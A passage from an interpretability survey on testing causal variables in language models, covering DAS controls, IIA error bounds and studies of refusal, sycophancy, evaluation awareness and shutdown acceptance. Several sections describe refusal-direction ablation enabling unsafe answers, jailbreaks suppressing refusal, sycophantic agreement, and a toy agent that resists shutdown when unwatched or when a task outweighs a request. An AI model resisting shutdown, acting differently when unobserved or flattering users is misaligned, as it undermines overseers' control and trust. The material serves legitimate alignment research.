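### The same score against two baselines

Suppose that DAS reaches an IIA of 0.90 on a trained network, that guessing would score 0.50, and that the same search on untrained networks scores 0.85 on average. All the figures in this example are invented. One way to compare the baselines is to ask how much of the possible improvement the trained network achieves:

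(0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

(0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.33

The alignment achieves 80% of the possible improvement over chance, but only a third of the possible improvement over the untrained networks. If three of 20 untrained networks score 0.90 or more, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the result is weak evidence that the trained network has learned anything relevant.

The trained network may compute the variable, and the search may have found it, so the comparison does not show that 85 points of the network's score are an artifact of the search. But because the search does nearly as well without any learned variable, we can't tell from the score whether it found one in the trained network. Suppose the researcher now allows only rotations, and the scores fall to 0.86 for the trained network and 0.52 for the untrained ones. The trained network's lower IIA is now much stronger evidence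 that it computes the variable, because the untrained networks score far below it.

The right baseline is the score of an irrelevant location on the same swaps, which can be well above the score for guessing. In the conjunction network, for example, even a unit that never varied scored 0.75.

### Arbitrary targets and rival algorithms

To test an arbitrary target, the researcher keeps the same network and search but changes the effect a swap must have to count as successful. In the carry experiments with Llama, for example, swaps had to change the answer by 3 instead of 10.

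The arbitrary rule has to be consistent. If the researcher just shuffles the predicted answers among the swaps, no alignment can beat chance on new swaps, so almost any real result will look good by comparison. The rule should also use outputs that the model readily produces in that context. A control with "dog" and "seven" would probably have failed for the false link between gender and verbs, which would have made the link look genuine. Success on several arbitrary targets is therefore a strong warning about the claim, but failure on one is only weak support for it.

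Testing a rival algorithm means repeating the search with another algorithm that solves the task, using the same location, type of map, number of training swaps and number of random starts. Equal effort matters because a rival can score low merely because its alignment is harder to learn. The most useful test swaps are those where the algorithms predict different outputs, since at most one prediction can be right. Even after this test, an untested algorithm may fit equally well.

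### New inputs and unchanged variables

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines two of the controls. The benchmark covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities and 928 Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. A city's attributes include its country, language, continent and time zone. The benchmark keeps mainly the facts that the model gets right, so that a failed swap does not merely reflect a gap in the model's knowledge. Sun and colleagues later used it to evaluate HyperDAS.

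Suppose a subspace supposedly holds a city's continent. The base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". After the swap, the model should answer "Asia". The researcher then makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". For an attribute A, the benchmark calculates:

Cause(A) = share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value of A

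Iso(A) = share of swaps after which another attribute keeps its base value, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle(A) = ½ × (Cause(A) + Iso(A))

Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, so Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a loss for unwanted changes in every other attribute. They tested the methods on Llama2-7B, both on new entities in familiar wording and on familiar entities in new wording.

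| What the swap replaces | New entities | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace found by DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace found by multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Replacing the whole activation scores about 40 without trying to separate the attributes, so a score of 57 is less impressive than it looks. Larger subspaces generally had higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores. The subspace that ordinary DAS found for a city's continent changed the answer about its time zone in 62% of swaps. The subspaces that multi-task DAS found in early layers did not work on new entities.

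None of the five supervised methods could separate some attributes. Changing a city's country tended to change its language as well, and latitude and longitude also changed together. If the model uses the country to work out the language, a correct swap of the country should change both, so this is not necessarily an error in the alignment. The researcher therefore has to state in advance which variables depend on the target, and require only the others to stay the same. For example, if a model supposedly checks who is entitled to correct it, swapping entitlement should change whether it accepts a shutdown request, but not its answer when asked for the requester's name.

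In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) applied this requirement to carrying in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Probes recovered the carry from the model's activations. Dalton then used Boundless DAS to swap the carry into one column, choosing problems in which only that column's digit should change. In 27 + 64, for example, removing the carry would turn 91 into 81. This rule excludes 37 + 64, where removing the carry would change two digits, turning 101 into 91.

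Dalton counted a swap as successful only if the complete answer was right. On 64 new pairs, swaps succeeded 12.5% of the time for the final Olmo model and 1.6% for an earlier training stage. The swaps often changed other digits too, which a looser measure, such as whether the target digit changed at all, would have missed. Dalton does not conclude that Olmo has no carry variable, because the search may have failed for other reasons.

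Both controls have limits. Testing on new entities and new wording covers only two of the ways inputs can differ, and checking other variables can detect changes only in those that researchers thought to measure.

### Simple maps, natural activations and removal

To control for the complexity of the alignment map, the researcher starts with whole neurons, then tries rotations, and moves on to reversible networks with more and more layers only if the simpler maps fail. At each step, the researcher also tests the same map on the untrained network. Because Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, reporting the whole series of results is better than reporting only the best score. The claim should rest on the simplest map that passes the other controls. This preference for simple maps can be wrong, since a network may encode a variable in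 a way that they miss.

To check whether swaps produce unnatural activations, a researcher can compare the distance between swapped and natural activations with the baseline distance among natural ones, as Grant and colleagues did. They also measured how far each swap moves an individual activation, but this is harder to interpret because any swap that changes a variable has to move the activation.

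A more direct check is possible when an actual input has the combination of values that the swap should create, as in the conjunction network. The researcher can run that input and compare its activation with the swapped one. In a language model the match can only be approximate, because sentences usually differ in other ways too. A large distance between the two activations is a reason to find out which pathway the swap activates, but it does not refute the claim.

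Removal tests whether the model needs the subspace during ordinary runs. If the columns of R are the directions that DAS found and h̄ is the average activation, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − RRᵀ(h − h̄)

Mean ablation sets the activation to its average within the subspace claimed to encode the variable and leaves the rest unchanged. The researcher then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random subspaces of the same size, as in the carry experiments with Llama.

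If removing the proposed variable barely reduces performance, the result is inconclusive, because backup components can take over. A large drop is most informative when it is concentrated in the inputs that depend on the variable. For example, removing a carry variable should cause errors mainly in sums that require a carry.

### How precise is an IIA?

Most studies report IIA as a single number from a limited sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies error bounds for such scores. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance and draws each swap independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true IIA lies within

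√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the measured one. For 1,000 swaps and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.69 / 2,000), or about 0.043. A measured IIA of 0.90 therefore means a true value between about 0.857 and 0.943. For Dalton's 64 pairs the margin is about 0.17. The success rate of 12.5% could then reflect a true rate of almost 30%, which would still be far from reliable control.

The formula is valid only if the swaps are independent. A thousand inputs yield a million ordered pairs, but these pairs reuse the same inputs, so a researcher can't use n = 1,000,000.

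The formula also fails if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance of a lucky result. Asiaee's simplest solution divides the permitted error probability δ among all possible stopping points, with 6δ / (π²n²) assigned to the check after n swaps. The bound then holds at every n at once, but the margin after 1,000 swaps grows from 0.043 to about 0.095.

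A second method narrows the margin when the results vary little. For each possible value m of the true score, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m. If m is the true value, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the researcher can therefore rule out any m for which the money reaches 20 units. If nearly every swap succeeds, the gambler quickly wins enough to rule out low values of m.

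Asiaee tested the bounds on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The proposed explanations were smaller versions of the network that kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each test swapped every retained unit with probability p and checked whether the original and the smaller version gave the same answer. The best version with 256 units agreed on 99% of tests when p was 0.1. The betting method needed 64 tests to establish that the true rate was at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. Across the experiments, betting typically reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

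When p was 0.5, agreement for the same version fell to about 69%, and none of the simplified networks could be certified at 90%. Only the severity of the swaps had changed, not the explanation or the network.

The bounds can also help compare rival explanations. Asiaee runs both explanations on the same inputs and swaps, then calculates a margin for the difference between them. In one comparison, two ways of simplifying the network differed by 0.033. The simpler method of calculating the margin gave 0.067, too wide to tell them apart, while the betting method gave 0.016, narrow enough to show a difference.

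A researcher may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. This would distort an ordinary average, so Asiaee mixes these swaps with ones from the original distribution and weights each result by its original probability divided by its new one. The weighted average still estimates the original IIA, and if 30% of the swaps come from the targeted source, no weight exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. But targeting did not clearly reduce the number of tests needed in the experiments. The best targeted method needed a median of 118 tests to show that agreement was below 70%, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling. It needed 3,800 tests to certify agreement of at least 90% in a borderline case, compared with 1,217 for ordinary sampling.

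Choosing the best of many results requires a further correction. If a researcher tests 32 layers and reports the highest score, the simplest correction is to divide δ by 32. With 1,000 swaps per layer and no early stopping, the margin grows from 0.043 to about 0.060.

These bounds apply to an alignment the researcher has already chosen, so the test swaps must be separate from those used in the search. They do not measure how much the result would change if the search started from different random directions. Asiaee also stresses that they do not establish whether the explanation captures the right causal structure. A reversible map can score perfectly on an untrained language model, and the bounds would apply to that score just as they would to the score of a genuine variable.

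## Which dispositions of language models have been tested this way?

Most interchange studies concern arithmetic, grammar or names, because for these tasks a short algorithm can predict the answer after every swap. For example, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies distributed alignment search (DAS) to syntax, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies it to differences between numbers and between units.

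A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as giving way to a user who disagrees. Dispositions are harder to test than features of the prompt because an interchange intervention takes its new value from another input, so it can only test something that differs between inputs. Prompts differ in whether the user has stated an opinion, but the model's readiness to follow that opinion may be much the same on all of them, in which case no source input can supply a different value. It therefore matters whether the variable in a study of a disposition is a feature of the prompt or a tendency of the model. It also matters whether the researchers swapped activations or only added or removed a direction.

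### Following the context or prior knowledge

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, studied how a model chooses between text in its prompt and what it learned in training. A prompt might state that the capital of France is London and then ask what the capital is. The right answer is Paris if the instructions are to ignore the context, and London if they are to use only the context. The researchers looked for a variable, the intent, that records which source the model should follow.

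They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and then swapped the outputs of its attention layers between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Swapping the outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token was enough to switch the answer in either direction. When the swap introduced the instruction to follow the context, the probability of "London" stayed low until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to encode whether to follow the context, and later layers use this information to retrieve an answer.

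Minder and colleagues next learned a single direction u in the residual stream after layer 16, using the same kind of swap and loss as DAS. They tested it mainly by steering the model, deleting the instruction from the prompt and setting the projection onto u to 6 for "follow the context" and to −6 for "use prior knowledge". These values had worked well on separate validation data. A pair counted as a success only if the model answered the question correctly under both settings. The model succeeded on 83% of pairs, compared with 95% with the instruction in the prompt. The same direction reached 73% in the version of the model without the extra training, well above that version's score with written instructions. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

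A comparison of Llama versions gives better evidence that the model sets this variable itself. Versions that performed the task better had activations for the two instructions that were further apart along u, with a correlation of 0.908.

In these experiments, the intent comes from the instruction in the prompt. The steering results without an instruction suggest that the direction also affects a model's behavior when the prompt doesn't tell it what to follow. To establish a tendency, a researcher would have to show that the model's position along u on such prompts predicts which answer it gives. The description "follow the context" may also be too broad. Steering worked better when the model could copy the answer from the context, as with "(5 + 1)/2 = 7", than when it had to calculate with a changed fact, such as "5 + 1 = 8".

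### The beliefs of characters

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used interchange interventions to study how a language model tracks the beliefs of characters in a story, rather than an attitude of its own. In each story, two characters fill separate containers with drinks, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If the character could not have seen the container being filled, the right answer is "unknown". The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 stories whose questions it answered correctly.

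The proposed algorithm numbers the characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance. To answer a question, it finds the number of the drink that belongs with the character and container, then uses that number to look up the drink. The researchers call this step a lookback.

Replacing the number and replacing the drink should have different effects. Suppose the base story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. The source story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so its right answer, tea, comes first. Replacing the drink with the one from the source story should produce "tea". Replacing only the number should produce "beer", the first drink in the base story, although that is not the right answer for either story.

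Swaps at the last token matched both predictions. Between layers 34 and 52 they consistently produced "beer", and after layer 56 they produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to determine the answer's position before it retrieves the answer.

Prakash and colleagues also changed whether one character could see the other. Between layers 10 and 23, swapping the activations of the sentence that states this changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Between layers 24 and 31, swapping the activations of either this sentence or the question and answer tokens alone did not have this effect, but swapping both did. This fits the hypothesis that the model stores matching references in both places and needs them to agree.

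This is a full interchange test, with an algorithm, predicted answers and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It shows that researchers can test a variable as abstract as what someone knows. But the variable is a fact about the story, so the result isn't evidence about the model's own attitudes.

### Refusal

Trained chat models tend to refuse harmful requests, and most of the evidence about the mechanism comes from adding or removing directions in their activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) calculated one such direction as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction at every layer and token reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers, while adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

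These interventions do not show whether the direction represents that a request is harmful or that the model is going to refuse it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for the two, with harmfulness at the instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around refusal, suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. An algorithm for refusal would therefore need at least two variables, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. The tendency to refuse lies in how the model gets from the first, which is a feature of the prompt, to the second.

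Other researchers questioned whether there is only one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

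Steering along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. Removing the safety direction, however, largely eliminated refusals on safety grounds, while the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were unanswerable for other reasons.

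Joad and colleagues state that they did not aim to establish causal mediation. Their result is a warning for work on other dispositions, because a steering test that 11 different directions pass can't identify the variable the model normally uses.

### Agreeing with the user

Studies of sycophancy come closer to deference. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions together with a user's wrong opinion. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. It made little difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, as each model's rate varied by at most 4.4%. Activations for the different levels of claimed expertise also largely overlapped in the two models examined internally.

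Overlapping activations are weak evidence that a model ignores expertise, since a small difference could still matter. The model's behaviour is more informative. If its answer doesn't depend on who is speaking, we can reject, without an interchange intervention, an algorithm in which the speaker's authority determines the answer.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for the parts of a model that carry the user's opinion. They selected science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user endorsed a wrong answer. Into the run with the opinion, they swapped activations from the run without it, then measured how far this restored the original answer:

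Effect = (D_swap − D_base) / (D_source − D_base)

D is the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the user's answer. If D is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after the swap, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5.

As a control, the researchers wrote prompts that contained no opinion and exchanged the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, swaps into these prompts had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model begins to retrieve its answer. Swaps into prompts with an opinion had an effect from around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model retrieves an answer.

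A small group of attention heads in the earlier layers carried this signal. Disabling them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads. The researchers then measured each head's effect with other kinds of prompt and compared the results with those for an opinion that names an answer:

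| What changes in the prompt | Correlation of head effects | Shared heads in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The question has no answer choices | 0.85 | 8 |
| The user objects after the model has answered, and names another answer | 0.73 | 8 |
| The user describes an answer without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| The user only asks "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

When the user expressed doubt without proposing an answer, different heads mattered, and they appeared to suppress the model's original answer. "Deference to the user" may therefore cover at least two mechanisms. Someone who tested only one kind of disagreement could easily give the variable too general a name.

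Chen and colleagues used interchange interventions as well as removal, but they measured changes in score rather than interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They also kept only questions on which the model gave way to the stated opinion. Their experiments show how an opinion in the prompt influences the model's answer, but not what makes the model follow one opinion and resist another, which is what would count as a disposition.

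### Awareness of being tested and acceptance of shutdown

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied this in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using probes, steering and the models' own statements. In the Olmo models, evaluation awareness was already present before fine-tuning, and the effects of steering grew with each stage of training.

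*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a large gap between what probes recover and what models do. After the researchers reworded the prompts, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy at identifying tests fell from 0.575 to 0.338, but a probe still separated tests from ordinary use almost perfectly. Steering an 8-billion-parameter model changed its results on three tasks, while steering in random directions had no effect. The paper calls the signal "partially causal". Researchers could use interchange interventions to study this signal, since being a test is a feature that can be swapped between inputs, but the evidence so far comes from probes and steering.

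The closest work on shutdown also relies on steering. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, had a very small model choose between accepting a shutdown and keeping a process running. He averaged the gradients of the difference between the two answers' scores to get a steering direction, then tried up to five strengths and kept the weakest one that changed the answer to acceptance. In the final test on 96 held-out shutdown scenarios, the method changed the answer in two, each time for only one order of the answer choices. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tested behaviour instead, using simple simulated worlds and language models prompted with a corrigible goal.

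As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used interchange interventions or DAS to test whether a language model has a variable for accepting human oversight or for awareness of being tested.

### When nobody can write the algorithm

One obstacle to such a study is that DAS needs a predicted answer for every swap, and there is no agreed algorithm for predicting when a model will defer. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, observe that IIA uses only the algorithm's final answer, so they replace the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the model's choice among them.

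For a multiple-choice question, the list is the four answer letters. If the model gives the second letter a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05, the list's total is 0.85. Dividing by this total gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), which the researchers call the model's reading. Under the simplest rule, the base should take on the source's reading after the swap. Another rule applies the change only to prompts where the variable matters. A search method such as DAS then looks for a subspace where the swap has the effect the rule specifies.

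With equal data and training, the method did about as well as DAS on the *MIB* benchmark. The more relevant test used school science questions, which no short algorithm can answer. After a swap, Gemma-2-2B gave its own answer to the source question in 94.8% of new pairs. In the 111 pairs where that answer was wrong, the swap still transferred it 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. Transferring the model's own answers, even wrong ones, is useful for studying dispositions because the aim is to explain what a model tends to do.

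The method still requires a hypothesis about the variable. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that it may be hard to list suitable answers for an abstract variable, and that a subspace can pass the test without being unique or part of the model's usual computation. For a shutdown request, the list might be "accept" and "decline", with a rule that copies the source's choice. The search could then succeed by finding the decision to accept, whatever led to it. In that case, it would succeed equally well in a model that defers only to its developers and in one that agrees with everyone.

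## Can "this model values oversight" be stated and tested as a causal variable?

A search can find a model's decision to accept shutdown without showing why the model accepts. The model might be following a fixed rule, avoiding a penalty, or giving weight to what the human wants. To test the last explanation, a researcher needs an algorithm for valuing oversight whose predictions differ from those of the other two. A simple candidate represents valuing as a weight on the human's request, and the model stops if that weight exceeds what it would gain by continuing.

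### Three algorithms for stopping

The following toy model is an invented illustration and does not describe any real system. An AI agent is working on a task. S is 1 if a human asks it to stop and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the agent takes itself to be watched and 0 otherwise. G is the value of finishing the task, either 1 or 3. Three algorithms could determine whether the agent stops:

- Rule: stop if S = 1.
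- Penalty: work out the penalty for carrying on, P = 4M. Stop if S = 1 and P is greater than G.
- Valuing: work out how much the request counts, D = wS, where w = 4. Stop if D is greater than G.

If nobody asks the agent to stop, it continues under all three. The next table shows what happens when someone does ask, and adds a task worth 5.

| Situation when S = 1 | Rule | Penalty | Valuing |
|---|---|---|---|
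| Watched, G = 1 or 3 | stop | stop | stop |
| Unwatched, G = 1 or 3 | stop | continue | stop |
| Watched, G = 5 | stop | continue | continue |
| Unwatched, G = 5 | stop | continue | continue |

The algorithms agree throughout the first row. If the agent believes it is being watched in every test, and no task is worth more than 3, we can't tell from its behaviour which algorithm it follows.

The second row would reveal Penalty without any intervention. But a request to stop may make the agent suspect a test, in which case no input combines S = 1 with M = 0. An interchange intervention can create the combination. In the base input, someone asks a watched agent to stop, and G = 3. In the source input, the agent is doing an ordinary task, nobody asks it to stop, and it takes itself to be unwatched, so P = 0. After we replace the base value of P with the source value, Penalty predicts that the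 agent compares 0 with 3 and continues. An agent that follows Rule or Valuing doesn't use P, so it still stops.

The swap needs a control, because the agent would also continue if the swap accidentally copied the absence of a request. The control uses a second source in which nobody makes a request but the agent believes it is being watched, so P is 4. Swapping in P from this source should not change the agent's decision to stop.

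The researcher needs the task worth 5 to separate Rule from Valuing. When G = 5 and S = 1, the agent should stop under Rule but continue under Valuing. D is always 0 or 4, so for tasks worth 3 or less, it exceeds G exactly when S is 1. On those tasks, swapping D always has the same predicted result as swapping S, so an alignment that scores perfectly could have found either variable.

Even this leaves a rival rule, which is to stop when asked unless the task is worth more than 4. This rule gives the same answers as Valuing unless requests vary in strength. If S is ½ for a hesitant request, D is 2, so Valuing stops a task worth 1 but not one worth 3, while the rival rule stops both. A researcher could add more exceptions to make the rival match, but would have to derive each one from Valuing's predictions.

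### The weight that never varies

These swaps test P and D, but the claim that the agent values oversight is about the weight w. D only measures how much a request counts on one occasion, and it is 0 whenever nobody asks. w is 4 on every input, so swapping it between two inputs changes nothing.

The experiment would still produce a perfect score. The algorithm also predicts no change after this swap, so if the network solves the task, any part of it that has the same activation on every input reaches an IIA of 1, including parts that have nothing to do with oversight.

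Replacing D with its value from an input without a request imitates setting w = 0, since D is 0 in both cases. The agent then behaves as if nobody had made a request, but it would also do so under Rule after a swap of S. The swap therefore confirms that the agent uses the request, but not whether it weighs the request against anything.

D can also meet all the criteria for representation that Geiger and colleagues adopt in their philosophical work, but w cannot. D carries information about the request, the agent uses it, and it is wrong if it is 0 when someone asks the agent to stop. Because w does not depend on the input, it carries no information about the input.

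A better comparison for w is a disposition such as fragility. A glass in thick packaging is still fragile, even if a blow doesn't break it. Likewise, an agent with w = 4 still gives weight to oversight when a task worth 5 outweighs the request. How often the agent stops is therefore a poor measure of w. Varying G to find where the agent switches from stopping to continuing is more informative. In the toy model it switches at 4, but the agent in Penalty also switches there when it believes it is being watched, so behaviour alone doesn't show what produces the threshold.

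### What the theory can express

Causal abstraction allows interventions on constants. An intervention on the algorithm can set w to 0, and the algorithm then predicts that the agent never stops. If w is instead part of the rule for D, the intervention replaces D = 4S with D = 0 × S. Geiger and colleagues prove that replacing rules has the same structure as setting variables, if each possible rule counts as a value of a new variable. "How a request turns into a reason to stop" can therefore be a variable, with values such as "4 × S" and "0 × S".

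Their interventionals, which transform an existing rule, also cover instructions such as "halve the weight, whatever it is".

The difficulty is finding a matching change in the network. In an interchange experiment, only activations that some input produces have a counterpart in the algorithm. Since w is 4 for every input, no activation in the network corresponds to "w = 0". The claim about w is well defined, but this experiment can't test it unless the alternative value comes from a source other than running the same model on another input.

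### Swapping between models

The weight w is the same for every input, but training can change it. Suppose model A has w = 4, and model B, an earlier checkpoint of A, has w = 0. Both receive the same request to stop (S = 1), with G = 3, so any difference in D comes from what training changed. The researcher copies the activation that supposedly holds D from B into A, and A should now continue. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this kind of patching, between two models given the same input, from the usual kind, between two inputs to the same model.

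In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) made swaps of this kind for several dispositions. As a language model writes an answer, it stores values for every earlier token in a KV cache and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks each, then copied the cache from each fine-tuned model into the original and vice versa.

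Dispositions largely transferred with the cache. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% before. When the original model generated its answers using the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer, the rate was 4.8%. Sycophancy also transferred substantially. Capabilities such as extracting records from text mostly did not transfer, and seemed to depend on the fine-tuned weights being used to generate the answer.

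A few positions accounted for most of the change, including the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start), the markers between turns and the last token of the prompt. For models trained on risky financial advice or extreme sports, copying just the system prompt's cache moved the predicted words towards those of the fine-tuned model. A token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so the activations at a fixed system prompt are the same whatever the user writes next. Part of the disposition in these models therefore lay in activations that interchange between user prompts could not have detected, although a swap between models did.

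Copying the whole cache still transfers everything that training changed there. For instance, the two checkpoints might differ in how well they recognise a request to stop rather than in how much weight they give it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) separated these possibilities for judgements about whether a negated statement is true. Several base models often answered incorrectly, although probes recovered the statement's truth from their activations almost perfectly. Later training corrected the answers. In the four models where Laubrock tried to locate this correction, it lay by the middle layers at the positions after the statement, where the model turns what it has read into an answer. In earlier layers, the activations of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one model. The corresponding result for oversight would be that both checkpoints recognise the request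 equally well, but it outweighs the task only in the later one.

To copy D without the rest, the researcher needs a subspace in each model. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends DAS to learn one for each. If Q_A and Q_B are the alignment maps for the two models, and K keeps only the coordinates for the variable, the swap is

h′ = Q_A⁻¹( (1 − K) Q_A h_A + K Q_B h_B )

The swaps have to work in both directions and within each model. Grant used the method to compare versions of a small language model that had learned to be toxic or non-toxic, and reports that it reveals the difference.

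The objection to this approach is that models can be too easy to combine. Grant cites work that joined parts of networks trained on notably different tasks. A learned map between two models can also use directions that have no effect on behaviour in the model they come from. And nobody trained the hybrid of the two models, so its behaviour may reflect neither. One control is to repeat the swap with a third model that was trained for just as long on something unrelated to oversight. If that swap also makes A continue, the effect is not specific to w.

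### Characters with different weights

A prompt can also change the weight if the model has learned several. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character had five random weights from −100 to 100 for attributes such as ceiling height, and preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The model saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate the model's weights from new choices, and the estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84. Training can therefore teach a model a trade-off that it applies when the prompt names a particular character.

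This makes w an ordinary variable that we can swap. In the toy model, let w be 4 for character A and 2 for character B. In the base input, someone asks A to stop. In the source input, the character is B and nobody asks, so w is 2 and D is 0.

| Value of the base task | No swap | Swap w | Swap D |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 1 | stop | stop | continue |
| G = 3 | stop | continue | continue |

After w is swapped, the request counts for 2, which outweighs a task worth 1 but not one worth 3. The row for G = 1 distinguishes w from D, and the row for G = 3 shows that the swap changed w.

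In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the character training on Qwen3-32B, whose activations and weights researchers can inspect. They stored the new preferences in an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's layers. To find where the preferences were, they removed the adapter's layers in sequence for each of two stages of training. At the second stage, the model's choices depended on layers five or six places earlier than at the first.

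They also asked the model to state its weights. At the earlier stage, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but only at about 0.25 with the weights it reported. At the later stage, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can thus make a trade-off consistently but describe it wrongly, so asking it whether it values oversight can't replace measuring w.

Atkinson and colleagues located the preferences by switching parts of the adapter off and on, which doesn't test the predictions in the table. But their setting would suit such a test because the true weights are known. It is also much simpler than oversight, with only five attributes that add together.

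The main objection to using characters is that the weight may apply only to the role. If a model ignores a shutdown request while playing a defiant robot, that may reveal nothing about how it normally treats such requests. To test this, a researcher would have to copy w from a character into a prompt that names no character and check that the switching point moves to that character's value. The activation at the same location on ordinary prompts should also predict where the model switches without intervention. If either test fails, the search has found a variable for playing roles, which the model may not use otherwise.

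### Changing the weight by hand

A researcher could instead set the supposed location of w to a value that no input produces. This is a form of steering, and it is easy to mistake a push towards stopping for a higher weight. Suppose the agent faces a task worth 5 and someone asks it to stop. Raising w from 4 to 6 makes it stop, since 6 is greater than 5. Adding 2 directly to D also gives 6, so the agent stops in that case too.

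The two differ when nobody asks the agent to stop. With w = 6, D is 6 × 0 = 0, and the agent continues with a task worth 1. With 2 added to D instead, D is 2, and the agent stops the same task. Steering experiments on deference should therefore include situations without a request. They should also check the size of the effect. If one setting moves the switching point from 4 to 6, the researcher can use that result to predict the switching point for another setting and then test the prediction.

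Passing both tests would be real evidence, but the intervention sets a value that no ordinary run produces, so it may work through a pathway that is normally inactive.

The last option is to change the rule in the network by editing the parameters that turn S into D. *Weight Patching* describes copying parameters from a specialised model into its base model and using activation patching to trace the resulting signal. If the parameters that determine w lie in a few components, copying them from B into A should lower the switching point without affecting how A recognises requests.

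But many edits would make an agent less willing to stop, and the theory does not determine which of them changes w alone. A researcher who accepts only edits with the predicted effects falls into the circularity that Jørgensen and colleagues describe. The researcher could avoid this by choosing an edit using shutdown requests, then testing the same edit on other requests. If it did not have the predicted effects there, that would count against the claim.

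### Must one alignment hold across situations?

"Values oversight" is meant to cover shutdown, retraining, corrections to a plan and requests nobody has thought of yet. A researcher could get a high IIA every time by fitting a separate alignment for each kind of request, but this would support several narrow claims instead of a general one. Geiger and colleagues' argument about explanation favours a stricter test, in which the researcher finds the alignment on one kind of request and applies it unchanged to the others.

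Some evidence suggests that models weigh considerations differently in different situations. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) estimated how risk-averse 12 models were in an investment task. All were risk-averse, but their preferences shifted when the prompt changed. Their preferences also violated the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on which other options are available. *JudgeProfile* (2026) modelled how language models trade off qualities when grading answers. It found that one fixed set of weights per judge could not capture the trade-offs, and suggests using weights that depend on context.

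A weight can even reverse. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the data used to fine-tune a model to tell human writing from AI writing. The model's judgements improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it now rated human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. Training a model to defer in office tasks might similarly make it less deferential in other settings.

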